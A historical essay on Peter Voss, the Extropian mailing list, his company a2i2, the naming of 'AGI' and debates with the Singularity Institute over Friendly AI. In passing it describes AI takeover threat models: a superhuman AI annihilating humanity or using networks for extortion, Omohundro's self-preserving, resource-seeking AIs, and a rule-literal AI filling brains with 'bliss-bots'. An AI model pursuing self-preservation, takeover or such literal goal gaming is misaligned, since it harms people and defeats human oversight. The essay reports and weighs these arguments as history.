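# Peter Voss and Adaptive AI (a2i2) among the Extropians, transhumanists and the Singularity Institute

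## Voss among the Extropians in the 1990s

Peter Voss is a German-born entrepreneur who made his money in business software in South Africa and moved to the United States in 1995. He has spent most of the time since then trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and reason across many domains. He founded Adaptive AI Inc. (a2i2) in December 2001 to build one. Before that he took part in the discussions of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists centred in California who argued by email about immortality, nanotechnology and thinking machines.

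Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the younger Extropians, helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in 2000 to build an AI that improves itself. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came to treat the safety of such a machine as the central problem. Voss, by contrast, came to expect that AGI would do no harm unless somebody designed it to. He sounded much more worried in his earliest known statements on the subject, from August 1996.

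Voss moved from Germany to South Africa at twelve. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Peter Voss*, he started work as a production electrician on diesel generating sets, rose to test engineer, then designed large static inverters (which turn direct current into alternating current) and "fell in love with software". In 1979 he set up Electronic Designs, which built custom microprocessor systems for industry. His second firm sold complete computer systems to medium-sized businesses. Its big success was an enterprise resource planning package, software for running a company's accounts, purchasing and supply chain. Voss took this firm public in 1987 with a staff of 400 (on the Johannesburg stock exchange, according to TechEmergence's podcast *AI in Business*) and sold it in 1992.

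Sources conflict on the second firm's dates. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's version of Voss's biography, it began three years after the first and went public "after 13 years" in 1987, which would put its start in 1974. *About Peter Voss*, an older version of the same biography, puts the gap between the two firms at one year, and *Peter Voss*, a profile on a podcast site, says the company went public seven years after it started. A start in 1980 fits both. The thirteen years probably run from 1979 to the sale.

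The sale left Voss financially independent, and he used the freedom to study how intelligence develops in humans, how to measure it, and what AI researchers had already tried. The fragility of ordinary software had prompted his interest. The older biography dates his AI research from the early 1990s, so he had already been working on it for some time when he came to the United States and met the Extropians.

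### The list

The Extropian movement began with a magazine, according to *The Extropian Creed* (2000) by Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several Extropians. Max More, a philosopher trained at Oxford, and a friend who wrote as T.O. Morrow published fifty copies of the first issue of *Extropy* in 1988. An email list followed in 1991, a first conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. The Extropy Institute, with More as its president, was behind the magazine and these later projects. "Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy, and *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Extropianism was a kind of transhumanism, the view that people should use science and technology to go beyond present human limits. It differed from other kinds because most Extropians wanted little or no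 government, and Goertzel suggested that the movement could simply be called "libertarian transhumanism".

Most Extropian activity took place on the Extropians' mailing list. It drew thousands of subscribers over the decade, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, and most people who called themselves Extropians had never met another one, though small groups did meet in California, Washington and Boston. Posters included More, the economist Robin Hanson, the Swedish computer scientist Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky was a subscriber by November 1996, when he wrote to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* (Yudkowsky 1996, *Nanotechnology*). He complained that numerous Extropians had talked of contacting this person but none had done so.

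One surviving discussion dates from September 1998, when list members spent two weeks on the "singularity", an idea they had taken from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Finney (1998), a regular on the list, responded to the common remark that people could no more understand their superhuman successors than an insect can understand people. He argued that insects predict the few things about humans that matter to them rather well. A butterfly, for example, avoids large animals, and that is usually enough. Vinge joined in and reduced the idea to two claims: superhuman intelligence seems a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and once it exists, further progress will be harder to understand than any in the past. Hanson, who had hoped for something definite enough to test, then gave up ("O.K. Uncle").

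The acquaintances lasted, and in January 2026 Voss introduced More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, another veteran of the list, at an online debate about the future of AI, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026).

### "I'll die trying!"

On 25 August 1996 David Musick, a list member, argued that AI far beyond human ability was only a matter of time. He saw no reason to think people would keep control of it past a certain point, and he doubted that present forms of life would have much chance against it. He regarded this as survival of the fittest, a principle he thought everyone supports when they are the fittest, and it did not trouble him much.

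Voss (1996) replied the same day in *Controlling AI*. He accepted the forecast and added that AI would be the "singularity" event, more so than nanotechnology, the manufacture of things atom by atom, in which many Extropians had placed their hopes. He reasoned that nanotechnology would stay quite limited without AI, whereas AI would be able to develop nanotechnology. On the question of control, he wrote "I'll die trying!" and offered two strategies.

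One strategy was to sort out human values before AI "outsmarts us totally". Voss wanted major breakthroughs in philosophy, ethics and psychology. If people could work out the purpose of their lives, how they arrive at their values and how they motivate themselves to act on them, they would have a chance of developing AI that shared their purposes. He supposed that an AI would have some basic mechanism of pleasure and pain and some preassigned goals, which reminded him of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The other strategy was to build AI first as an extension of human minds, increasing people's knowledge, IQ and creativity before AI became too autonomous. Others on the list called this intelligence augmentation. Voss thought both strategies depended on designers who knew what they were doing and why, and who did not leave the design to random or evolutionary processes. He hastened to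 add that he was no statist and meant good scientific practice, not regulation.

In this post, Voss assumed that an AI would share human purposes only if its makers did the hard work in time, and that even then they would have only "a chance". This is close to the problem Yudkowsky later took up under the name Friendly AI, and it differs from Voss's own later claim that a rational machine would be a moral one.

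Within a day, Sandberg objected in his reply to *Controlling AI* (1996) that it is very hard to give an AI preassigned goals, because one that is flexible enough, or that evolves, will probably change them. If life has some goals that are stable under evolution, self-evolving machines may drift towards those too, but that depends on whether ideas evolve by the same rules as genes. Even a finished science of ethics would therefore not be enough, because somebody would still have to keep the values stable in a system that keeps altering itself. A day later, in *Thinking about the future*, Sandberg (1996) borrowed an idea from the novelist David Brin to get round the coding problem. He proposed bringing up an AI rather like a human child so that it would acquire human values.

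Sandberg much preferred the plan to extend human minds, which he called "ideal". He argued that if AI starts out as part of people's minds, the two will come to depend on each other, and humans will enter the posthuman world as an old but important subsystem, a bit like the brainstem. Voss liked the image and remarked that it might just protect people from "rogue AIs". But the argument relies heavily on the brainstem comparison. Brains keep their brainstems because evolution can't redesign the whole brain from scratch, and a superhuman AI might well be able to redesign the whole system. Neither man addressed this problem, and Voss's known posts contain no answer to the objection about changing goals.

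More sided with Voss. In his own reply to *Controlling AI* (1996) he "thoroughly" agreed, promised to encourage AI researchers to build in values that would make their systems less likely to destroy humans or disregard their interests, and said he would much rather support machines that augment human intelligence. He also guessed that the danger was not pressing, because the money was in specialised systems, for air traffic control or for inventing drugs, and he saw little commercial interest in a humanlike intelligence. He still expected somebody to put the pieces together eventually, just to show that it could be done. In a second post that day, under *Thinking about the future* (1996), More argued that superhuman AI would probably arrive before really good robots did. He thought it would therefore run on the computer networks that people rely on for everything crucial, and could use them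 to commit extortion on a massive scale if it had the motive.

### Egoism and the life-force

Musick had no objection to being replaced by something better, and some of the movement's heroes were harsher. Goertzel quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec telling an interviewer in 1993 that people will be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket", and that what matters in the long run is what is left over.

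Voss answered that his own life mattered more to him than the theory of evolution did. Seeing AI happen was important to him, but never more important than his survival and well-being. He valued AI only so far as it expanded his life and the lives of people dear to him.

Stephen de Vries, another list member, tested this. He had already asked whether Voss wanted to live on through his genes or his memes. In *AI at all costs* (1996), a post that the list's archive misdates to 2002, he divided would-be immortals into those who want to go on living in their present minds and bodies and those who do not care what becomes of the "I" so long as its descendants are better. De Vries belonged to the second group. He was loyal to complexity and to a "life force" that he believed permeates everything alive. He refused to stand in the way of a superior intelligence, but because he considered the life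 force his real self, he denied that he was asking for self-sacrifice.

In *Re: AI at all costs* (1996), Voss made two objections to the argument. First, he said the division was false, because he and people like him did not want to keep their current minds and bodies. They wanted to transform them step by step and so preserve their identity. Second, he said de Vries had confused being alive with being life. A person has life-force, if one likes the word, and so do other creatures, but the person is not identical with it, so giving up the person for its sake is self-sacrifice in the ordinary sense. Voss wrote that he had to regard anyone who truly believed he could be sacrificed to the life-force as "extremely dangerous". He called this "scary" and saw it as altruism again, the sacrifice of the self to a higher good such as God, race, country, nature or progress.

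Voss's use of "altruism" as a term of abuse comes from Ayn Rand, the Russian-born American novelist. Her philosophy, Objectivism, centres on ethical egoism, the view that the right thing to do is to look after one's own interest. A university course page, *Ethical Egoism*, quotes her as saying that every man is an end in himself and that achieving his own happiness is "his highest moral purpose". Rand used "altruism" to mean the doctrine that a person ought to live for others, which she thought led people to accept being sacrificed for church or state. To church and state, Voss added evolution and machines as things people might be sacrificed for.

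He did not name Rand in these posts, so the evidence for the connection is his vocabulary and what he said later. In a 2005 interview with The Atlasphere, a website for admirers of Rand, Voss recalled discovering her work about twelve years earlier, which would be around 1993, after he sold his company and before he moved to America. He said that it felt like "coming home", that Rand had helped him clarify his values and business ethics, and that her theory of knowledge, especially her account of concepts and context, had inspired crucial parts of his theory of intelligence. He disagreed with her about free will. Rand held that a free choice has no prior cause, and if human reason requires such choices, a deterministic machine can never have it. Voss spent several months writing up a solution to this problem, quite possibly the essay that his biographies list as *The Nature of Freewill*.

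None of this made him unusual on the list. In May 1998 one member said that many Extropians were interested in Objectivist ideas and that the two groups went to the same lectures. The poster Technotranscendence (1998) agreed in *Objectivism and Extropianism*.

Egoism gave Voss a firm reason to care whether AI turned out well, which Musick and de Vries lacked. But the reason was narrow, because it covered Voss and the people he loved and did not directly extend to strangers or people not yet born. An egoist of this kind who came to believe that AI was the most likely way to save himself from dying of old age would have a strong reason to develop it quickly.

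### Values or institutions

Voss also argued with Robin Hanson that week, continuing what he called in *Re: Controlling AI* (1996) "my endless (but enjoyable) debate with Robin".

Hanson had criticized More for attributing "too much to values and too little to social institutions". He gave two examples in *Re: Thinking about the future* (1996). The United States is not usually at war with Mexico, but this has little to do with how much Americans personally value the lives of Mexicans. Tall people have not slaughtered short people, and affection is not the reason. Armies deter other states, laws deter criminals, and people need one another in various ways. Hanson therefore thought that people have little to fear from AIs that are not enslaved and that own property, make alliances and otherwise belong to the same institutions as humans, although they would have reason to fear an AI that did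 their job better for less money.

Voss replied that institutions are themselves caused by and based on values. His example was the Extropy Institute, which existed first of all because certain people valued certain things. He concluded that philosophy could help people find the values that would give them the institutions they wanted.

Voss may well be right about where institutions come from, but that doesn't quite answer Hanson's point. Bostrom, who admitted he knew very little social science, asked on 27 August (1996) whether Hanson meant that human values are roughly constant or are mostly shaped by society. Hanson replied later that day (1996) that he meant neither. He was arguing that the threat of punishment by courts or armies keeps the peace in many different circumstances, even among parties who want very different things. On this view, institutions, once they exist, restrain even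 those who don't share their founders' values. That is the claim that matters for AI, because it would make the problem of Voss's first strategy much less urgent.

The deterrence argument depends on how strong the AI is, because deterrence works on a party that others can hurt or that needs them. A week later Bostrom contended that a single full-blown superhuman AI, if malicious, would more likely than not be able to annihilate humanity within decades. Clemmensen (1996), in the same thread, thought weeks would be enough. A moderately inventive AI could add computing power to itself, grow more intelligent, and use that intelligence to find further improvements. Laws and armies would do little to deter such an AI, so the question of what it wants becomes important again. Voss had suggested that Hanson's view of which AIs to fear would make a good separate thread, but there is no sign that he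 joined this one.

### Other traces

Three posts in three days are a small sample, and Voss must have written a good deal more, since an endless debate would take many emails. The record is thin partly because of how the list was run. Harvey Newstrom, a long-standing member quoted in Yudkowsky's *Re: Nextropians* (1999), recalled that the list had once been open only to paying members, that they were not allowed to pass on postings, that nobody had archived the early days, and that any archives that did exist were unpublished. Yudkowsky, who believed that five years of posts were gone, compared the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria. More (1999) told him to relax, because the list was in fact archived. But that archive is in private hands, so it is no help to historians, and anything Voss wrote before the summer of 1996 would be there, if anywhere.

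His biographies also list an essay called *Extropy NOW!*, but only its title is known. The Extropy Institute held conferences in 1994, 1995, 1997 and 1999. No record has been found of Voss speaking at any of them, or of his part in the local meetings in California.

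## The EXTRO-5 conference and the founding of a2i2, 2001–2002

The Extropy Institute held its fifth conference, EXTRO-5, in San Jose, California, from 15 to 17 June 2001. According to the Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits*, Voss sat on a panel about "Convergent or Divergent Super-Intelligence" with More, Sandberg and the science-fiction writer Marc Stiegler. Superintelligence here means an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. While planning the session that March, More (2001) wrote in *EXTRO-5* that its question was whether people could keep up with AIs "by integrating with technology". His long list of possible speakers included Sandberg but not Voss. Yudkowsky spoke on a separate panel about how to make a superintelligence friendly.

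The Extropy Institute lists Voss on two panels at EXTRO-3 in August 1997, one about investing and the other about whether AI would arrive gradually or as a singularity. Hanson, who had debated Voss before, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, were also on the AI panel. The institute also lists the superintelligence panel, with the same four names, under 1999. That is probably a copying error, since the 1999 conference was about biotechnology and More was still looking for speakers in March 2001.

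### Augmented people or machines

Amara Angelica, reporting on the panel in July 2001, described Sandberg as arguing for a soft takeoff through augmented humans. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, called "hard" if it takes hours or days and "soft" if it takes decades. Augmentation means raising human intelligence with implants, drugs, genetic changes or software. If takeoff is slow and people adopt each improvement as it arrives, machines may never get far ahead of them. The argument follows naturally from Sandberg's 1996 brainstem comparison.

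Stiegler looked to a global network instead. If the people and computers on a network can together do what none can do alone, superintelligence might emerge without changes to anyone's brain.

Voss expected machines to surpass human intelligence before enhanced people did. He said that experiments on people are slow and that people resist them, whereas a researcher can copy a machine and reboot it when something goes wrong. He added that a computer able to enhance us could enhance itself sooner.

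He was right about experiments with implants, drugs and genes. A genetic change to an embryo takes about twenty years to show its effect in an adult, and somebody has to live with the result if it fails. The conference organisers themselves complained of resistance. The Extropy Institute quoted a bioethicist who wanted to make longevity research "socially despicable", and it devoted a panel to overcoming "Bioconservatives and Technophobes". But software is a kind of augmentation too, and people can use a better search engine without an ethics committee's permission. The argument from slow experiments therefore hardly applies to Stiegler's network.

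Machines have an advantage because they can be copied. If a surgeon's trial on people takes a year and a programmer's trial on a program takes a day, the programmer gets 365 attempts for each one the surgeon gets. The programmer can also run many trials side by side and return to yesterday's version if today's is worse. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) added that engineers can document and debug their own designs, and that a machine can inspect its internal workings and read its own specifications. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, still makes a version of this argument, pointing out that evolution cannot plan ahead and that humans are merely the first generally intelligent system that worked.

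However, a faster rate of improvement does not show who will be ahead at a given date. People already have general intelligence, and Voss conceded in 2002 that his own near-term work "barely approaches higher-level animal cognition". He also expected that scaling a system to human level would take "very substantial resources", so running copies of it would take resources too.

A computer that can enhance people might be able to enhance itself sooner, depending on the kind of enhancement. A program that could redesign a human brain could presumably redesign its own code more easily, since it can read and change the code without surgery. But a spreadsheet makes an accountant more capable and cannot improve itself. Vinding argues more generally, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, that new machines come out of a large system of tools and collaborating people, in which human ingenuity is only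 one component. An AI as clever as one engineer therefore could not do what the whole system does. Voss's point about copying partly answers this, because somebody could run thousands of such AIs at once. They would still need laboratories and chip factories, so the difficulty Vinding describes seems to be more a delay to self-improvement than a barrier.

Voss has been right so far about the race itself, as software has improved far faster than human brains since 2001. By his own standards of 1996, though, this was bad news. His plan to start with AI as an extension of human minds fails if a machine that could extend people's minds will extend itself first, and Voss abandoned the plan by making this argument. He was left with only his other strategy, sorting out human values in time.

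Still, the hope of keeping up has lasted. Mindplex reported that participants in the January 2026 online debate again discussed augmenting human brains as a possibly safer path, and that Yudkowsky was sceptical.

### Four filters

Voss thought that hardly anybody was trying to build a machine that could win the race. In his 2002 essay, he gave what he called a short answer to why.

Voss estimated that 80% of people working in AI do not believe in general intelligence, only in a large collection of separate skills. Out of every 1,000 people, that leaves 200. By his estimate, 80% of those 200 think human-level AI is impossible or a very long way off, which leaves 40, and 80% of the 40 work on specialised projects for commercial or academic reasons, because the results come sooner. Of the remaining eight, he estimated that 80% have "a poor conceptual framework", which leaves 1.6 of the original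 1,000.

These figures are rhetorical. Voss had no survey behind them and called the list a "caricature" with more than a grain of truth in it. Small changes in the guess also change the result greatly. If each filter removes 70% of people, 8.1 in 1,000 are left, but if each removes 90%, only one in 10,000 is left. A pollster could ask researchers what they believe and what they work on, but judging a researcher's framework to be poor comes down largely to whether the researcher agrees with Voss.

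The filter about commercial work later applied, at least in part, to Voss himself. He told Faggella, in *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, that there are "tremendous commercial pressures to make your AI narrow", because hand-coding human knowledge into a system is always the quicker and cheaper way to get good results. By then Adaptive AI was selling automated telephone services, and Voss was using the proceeds to fund general AI research at a separate company.

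### "I have big plans for the company!"

On 10 December 2001, six months after EXTRO-5, Voss wrote to "Friends/ Futurist/ Thinkers" on the Extropians' list and on SL4, which Yudkowsky had founded for advanced discussion of the Singularity. In *Adaptive Intelligence Inc*, Voss (2001) explained that he had started a company under that tentative name to develop and sell an effective general intelligence engine, "probably also the first". He wanted staff, partners and investors. Programmers had to be bright and highly motivated, but they did not need experience in AI because the project covered "totally new territory". They could work part-time or from home, possibly with equity options.

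Daniel Ust, who posted as Technotranscendence, answered Voss in less than two hours. His field was software quality assurance, and he was willing to take a low-level programming job to get more experience. Justin Corwin wrote to Voss 37 minutes later. He was also looking for a position but wanted to hear more about the method. The next day Samantha Atkins, who had designed and led major software projects, offered to help Voss as a technical contributor.

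Other people were raising money in the same circles. At EXTRO-5, Goertzel talked to people about investing in a new bioinformatics firm, and he reminded them of this a week later in *Cognitive Bioscience* (Goertzel, 2001). The firm consisted of about a dozen former staff of Webmind, his AI company, which had recently dissolved.

a2i2 meant to build a general learning engine. According to Voss, programmers would supply only basic abilities, such as recognising and associating patterns, trying out actions and using feedback on whether they served a goal, and the program would learn everything else for itself. It would take in data through software senses, choose what to attend to, and store everything it learned in one network that reorganised itself as it grew, with no separate database of facts. Voss aimed first at the level of an animal or a young child. He left language and formal logic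 for later because he considered them elaborations of the same pattern processing, and he saw no need for robots, since Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking had shown how little a mind depends on full senses or movement. A single PC with 512 megabytes of memory was enough for the prototype. It was to be tested in two-dimensional virtual worlds, where it would watch over a secure building, name objects seen through a movable "eye", and find its way around obstacles to hidden rewards. Voss admitted that other programs had done all these things many times, but said his would do them without being programmed for the particular task. Eventually, the system was meant to understand its own design well enough to improve it.

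Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, described the design as unusual among neural-network projects for its "holistic architecture focused squarely on AGI". They also listed the Objectivist theory of knowledge among its inspirations. Voss had already cited Rand's book on the subject in his essay when he told The Atlasphere in 2005 about her influence on his theory of intelligence.

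In 1996 Voss had objected to leaving the design of AI to evolution because of concerns about control. In the essay he still objected, but now because evolved designs were inefficient and hard to understand, debug and maintain. He allowed that a system's goals might be built in, set from outside or "self-generated", but did not discuss which would be safest. He mentioned fear of AGI only once, as one reason why so few people worked on it. The essay was about engineering, so the lack of ethical discussion is only weak evidence that he had stopped worrying.

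A year after its founding, a2i2 was still small and short of cash. On 13 December 2002, *Seeking additional team members for AGI project* (Voss, 2002) advertised for one or two full-time people in Los Angeles to design and analyse training and testing tasks. Voss warned that the pay was "primarily in the form of equity and satisfaction".

### Who named AGI?

Voss has said on Intel's podcast InTechnology that he, Goertzel and Shane Legg coined the term "AGI" in 2002 while choosing a book title. Legg is a computer scientist from New Zealand who later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory.

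Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* gives a different account. He and Cassio Pennachin were editing the book under the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Legg, who had worked for him before, came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel does not mention Voss, but he does say that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the term in a 1997 article.

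Gubrud's definition, which a Stack Exchange contributor quotes, covers AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. This is close to what people mean by AGI today, so neither Voss nor Legg was the first to use the term.

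Voss was using both the phrase "artificial general intelligence" and its abbreviation before the year in which he says the three men invented them. On 23 December 2001 Voss (2001), in *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops*, invited possible partners, employees and investors to one-day sessions in San Diego, Los Angeles and the Bay Area that would introduce "my company's AGI model (artificial general intelligence)".

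Legg then almost certainly went to work for him. Stackforce's *Shane Legg*, a third-party copy of his career profile, lists him as a senior software engineer at "Adaptive intelligence inc." from January to October 2002, based in Wellington, New Zealand. Such a copy is not strong evidence by itself, but the company's name matches the tentative one in Voss's announcement, which also offered work from home. Voss also credited Legg as co-author of the section of his August 2002 essay that surveyed other people's research. The profile lists Legg at Webmind until May 2001, which fits Goertzel's recollection.

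So Legg may well have picked up the phrase from his employer and passed it on to Goertzel. Voss could also have got it from Legg, because Goertzel dates his request for titles only to "2002 or so", and Legg may have been in touch with Voss before joining the company. No known message shows which happened.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" was in the book's subtitle before it became the title. Voss's essay and Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) were both chapters for the book, and both men listed it as forthcoming under the title *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel and Voss each remember it coming out in 2005, but the copyright date is 2007. Gubrud had used the name ten years earlier, and Voss had been recruiting under it since 2001, but Goertzel and Pennachin wrote in the preface that this body of work "has not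 been given a name before" and that they were naming it.

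## Ties to the Singularity Institute and the dispute over Friendly AI

Voss announced a2i2 on SL4, a list where supporters of the Singularity Institute argued about the Institute's ideas, and the company continued to recruit there. In *Job*, Dienes (2005) advertised on the list for a chief technical officer who would hire up to 20 or 30 engineers and scientists to build the engine. At the time, Yudkowsky was telling the list's readers not to build such an engine until they knew how to make it safe.

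### What connected them

The best-documented tie between Voss and the institute is the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. Emerson (2007), then the institute's executive director, named Voss among the speakers in a press release, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*. A Hebrew blog post, *העתיד קרוב לליבי* (2007), reproduces the programme, which lists Voss's talk as "Increased Intelligence, Improved Life" and puts him on a panel with the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who spoke just before him.

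Bailey covered both talks for *Reason* magazine in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007). Voss told an audience of about 600 that AI would lower costs and end poverty in developing countries, and asked them to imagine the equivalent of 100,000 PhD scientists working on ageing around the clock. He also thought that a very clever personal assistant could guide people towards good moral choices. Bailey wondered whether anyone could ignore its "suggestions".

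Bailey called Voss's views "relatively sunny". Voss shared a panel with Omohundro, who had just argued against the view that AGI would be benign. Omohundro expected self-improving AIs to be ultra-rational economic agents that would try to preserve themselves and acquire resources, which could make them dangerous competitors even if nobody had designed them to do harm.

Speakers at the Summit didn't necessarily agree with the institute. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, used his talk to question whether progress was accelerating at all.

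The evidence for Voss's membership of SL4 is also good. Goertzel (2002), in *New Novamente team members sought*, named Yudkowsky, Voss and Legg as people on the list who were moving in roughly the same direction as he was and whose thinking he respected "considerably". Voss's known posts there are about his company, and none about Friendliness has been found, though the large archive may well contain one.

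The Lifeboat Foundation's profile of Voss is the source for two other ties. It lists a video of him in the "Singularity Institute Interview Series", which is a direct but slight link to the institute. It also lists a video of him and Yudkowsky at the First Annual Colloquium on the Law of Transhuman Persons, which connects him to Yudkowsky rather than to the institute.

There is no evidence that Voss advised the institute or gave it money. In May 2004 the institute sent its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004), which introduced two new directors, thanked volunteers by name and listed the donors for March and April. Voss does not appear in it, although one donor of $200 was anonymous. A single bulletin can't rule out a gift in another month or a place on a list of advisers. Old copies of the institute's staff pages would be the best place to check.

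### From speed to safety

Yudkowsky and others set up the institute in July 2000 to bring about the Singularity. Shortly before, Yudkowsky had written *The Plan to Singularity*, which he considered the first attempt to sketch a complete path to it. He wrote that he intended to spend his life "making it real".

In September 2000 Yudkowsky paused work on his main design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, to write what he expected to be a short companion paper about Friendly AI. It took him eight months. The draft he circulated in April 2001 was more than twice as long as the rest of the design document. He released version 1.0 as *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) on 15 June, the day EXTRO-5 opened. Goertzel called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

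At this point Yudkowsky still wanted to hurry. That spring he told another list member that slowing down would make AI more dangerous, partly because he worried about rogue factions working in secret. He complained that Bill Joy, the computer scientist who had called for an end to such research, treated a 60% risk to humanity's existence and a 20% risk as equally disastrous. Yudkowsky believed that if no choice was safe, this difference was what mattered, and that a careful group moving fast would bring the lower risk.

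Yudkowsky later lost confidence in his own early work. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled persuading another would-be AI builder to take Friendly AI seriously. The man then lamented that he had almost destroyed the world through carelessness. When Yudkowsky looked back in late 2002 at his AI proposals from 1997, he had to resist reacting the same way.

By May 2004 the institute's policy, according to Emerson's bulletin, was not to begin any project that might endanger humanity's existence until somebody had proved that the net result would be good for everyone. The design of the AI was close to completion, but "a great deal of work" remained on the theory of Friendliness, and the bulletin described *Creating Friendly AI* as an "informal precursor" to that theory. The institute was trying to raise $10,000, and a matching sum from major donors, to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary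 while he worked on the theory. That month he also revised his account of Friendliness in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). He joked in it that the text should not go badly out of date until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and later added that it had taken two days.

The same bulletin still recommended accelerating AI as the way to accelerate the Singularity, and the institute still planned to build the world's first AGI. That made it a competitor of a2i2, at least nominally, since Voss had also hoped that his engine would be the first. But the institute had ruled out starting until it could prove that the outcome would be good for all humanity. That is a very demanding standard, and nothing suggests that a2i2, which had been working on its prototype for more than two years, tried to meet it.

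### How a Friendly AI would work

In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI has one ultimate goal, Friendliness. It pursues every other goal, called a "subgoal", only because it expects that doing so will serve Friendliness. Self-improvement is one subgoal. The AI rewrites its own code because it predicts that a cleverer version will do more good. If it predicts that a change would make it less Friendly, it has no reason to make that change.

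This partly answers Sandberg's 1996 objection to Voss that a flexible AI will probably alter whatever goals its makers give it. An AI of Yudkowsky's kind would judge a new goal by the goal it already had, and so would normally refuse to replace it. But it could refuse only changes it foresaw. In *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, Goertzel (2001) guessed that even AIs explicitly programmed to be "warm & friendly" would drift, and that indifference to humans might be an "inexorable attractor", a state that such systems reach wherever they start. Yudkowsky reasonably asked what forces would create the attractor. Competition among many AIs might do so by favouring those that devote no resources to people, but that does not obviously apply to a single AI that deliberately rewrites itself.

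A stable goal is no use if it is the wrong one, and Yudkowsky was more ambitious in addressing that problem. In June 2002 he told SL4 that people misunderstood the purpose of *Creating Friendly AI*. They thought it was about stopping AIs from turning on their makers, but he had set out to answer the question "How can you make sure that it doesn't matter who the programmers are?"

He asked it for two reasons. The AI, or the effects of its choices, might last forever, so a small moral error by its programmers might never go away. A few programmers would also be acting on behalf of everyone alive, and he thought it would be deeply immoral for them to impose their own views on the future. He therefore wanted a procedure that would lead to the same good AI no matter who followed it.

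The young AI starts with its programmers' moral judgements and asks the programmers about any case those judgements don't cover. It then works out what caused the judgements. Some causes are peculiar to one programmer, but others, such as the emotion that makes it pleasant to help people, are common to people in general. The AI can then model what the programmer would have concluded if that emotion had been of typical strength, or as strong as possible. If the programmers recognise the result as a better morality than their own, the AI may decide that their statements were good because they were altruistic, and start to rely on altruism rather than on the statements. As it repeats this process, the programmers learn to trust its moral judgement over theirs. They release it when its judgement seems better than human on both morality and its own design.

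The procedure is clever, but it depends on the programmers' judgment at the point where they might be wrong. Bailey reported that Yudkowsky asked the audience at the 2007 Summit what values the ancient Greeks might have given an AI. Such an AI would presumably have prevented a civilisation that outlawed slavery. Under the 2002 procedure, Greek programmers should end up with something better than Greek values. But they would have to approve the early steps themselves, and a slave-owner might reject a morality without slavery as a programming error.

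Yudkowsky himself raised another difficulty, that the AI might begin to improve itself very rapidly before its moral education was finished. The programmers would have to either keep talking with it as it improved or give it in advance a description of the whole procedure good enough for it to complete alone. He admitted that both options had "certain risks".

### "When" or "if"

Voss wrote an essay, *SIAI's Guidelines for building "Friendly" AI*, about the institute's recommendations. The guidelines were a separate document from *Creating Friendly AI*, which supplied their background. Voss's biographies give the essay's title, but the title doesn't show whether he objected to the guidelines. No copy of the text has turned up, so any objections he made are not available in his own words.

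We know from a message of 14 May 2003 by Durant Schoon, who took part in discussions on SL4, that Voss did disagree. Five days earlier, in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had accused the institute of ignoring politics. Hibbard wanted governments to regulate AI. He also thought that designers should give an AI simple values based on human happiness and otherwise make sure only that it reasoned accurately.

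Schoon defended Yudkowsky, arguing that somebody could corrupt values that programmers had permanently fixed, whereas an AI that understood why it had its values could work them out again. Schoon also argued that an AI that followed the letter of a rule about happiness might fill everyone with microscopic "bliss-bots" that adjusted their brain chemistry. Schoon agreed with Yudkowsky that people who cannot ensure an AI's competence in choosing values should not try to build a mind, and wrote that Goertzel and Voss had "opposing views".

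That remark directly follows the claim that nobody should build a mind before solving the problem of values, so Voss was most likely rejecting that claim. He could have rejected it and still thought that safety mattered. Schoon suggested as much in a footnote, writing that the quarrel "may be" the familiar one about "when" to work on Friendliness, not "if". Schoon was on the other side of the argument and sounded unsure, so the footnote is only modest evidence of what Voss thought. If it is right, though, Voss's view had changed a lot since 1996, when he wanted people to sort out human values before AI outsmarted them.

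There is a sensible case for waiting. a2i2's prototype ran on one PC and aimed at the abilities of an animal, and it is hard to see how it could have threatened anybody. Researchers with a working system could test their ideas about its motives, but in 2003 Yudkowsky had to reason about a machine that did not exist. Goertzel later argued similarly, in a passage Hanson quoted in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, where he doubted that "provably safe" AGI was feasible and proposed experiments on early AGI systems to study both their ethics and their thinking.

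Schoon replied that there might be no later opportunity. He thought the dispute came down to how cautious people wanted to be and how seriously they took the possibility that a danger could arise too quickly for humans to correct. If an AI went from harmless to superhuman in a few days, its makers would have no chance to experiment on the stage in between or to add anything they had left out of the design.

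Yudkowsky did not think anyone had to be sure of a fast takeoff to accept this. In October 2000 he noted that Goertzel expected AI to grow more intelligent slowly, within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped either to change Goertzel's mind or to get him to agree that it made sense to "overdesign" for the fast case anyway. Overdesigning would waste some effort if the takeoff turned out to be slow, but a team unprepared for a fast one might lose everything.

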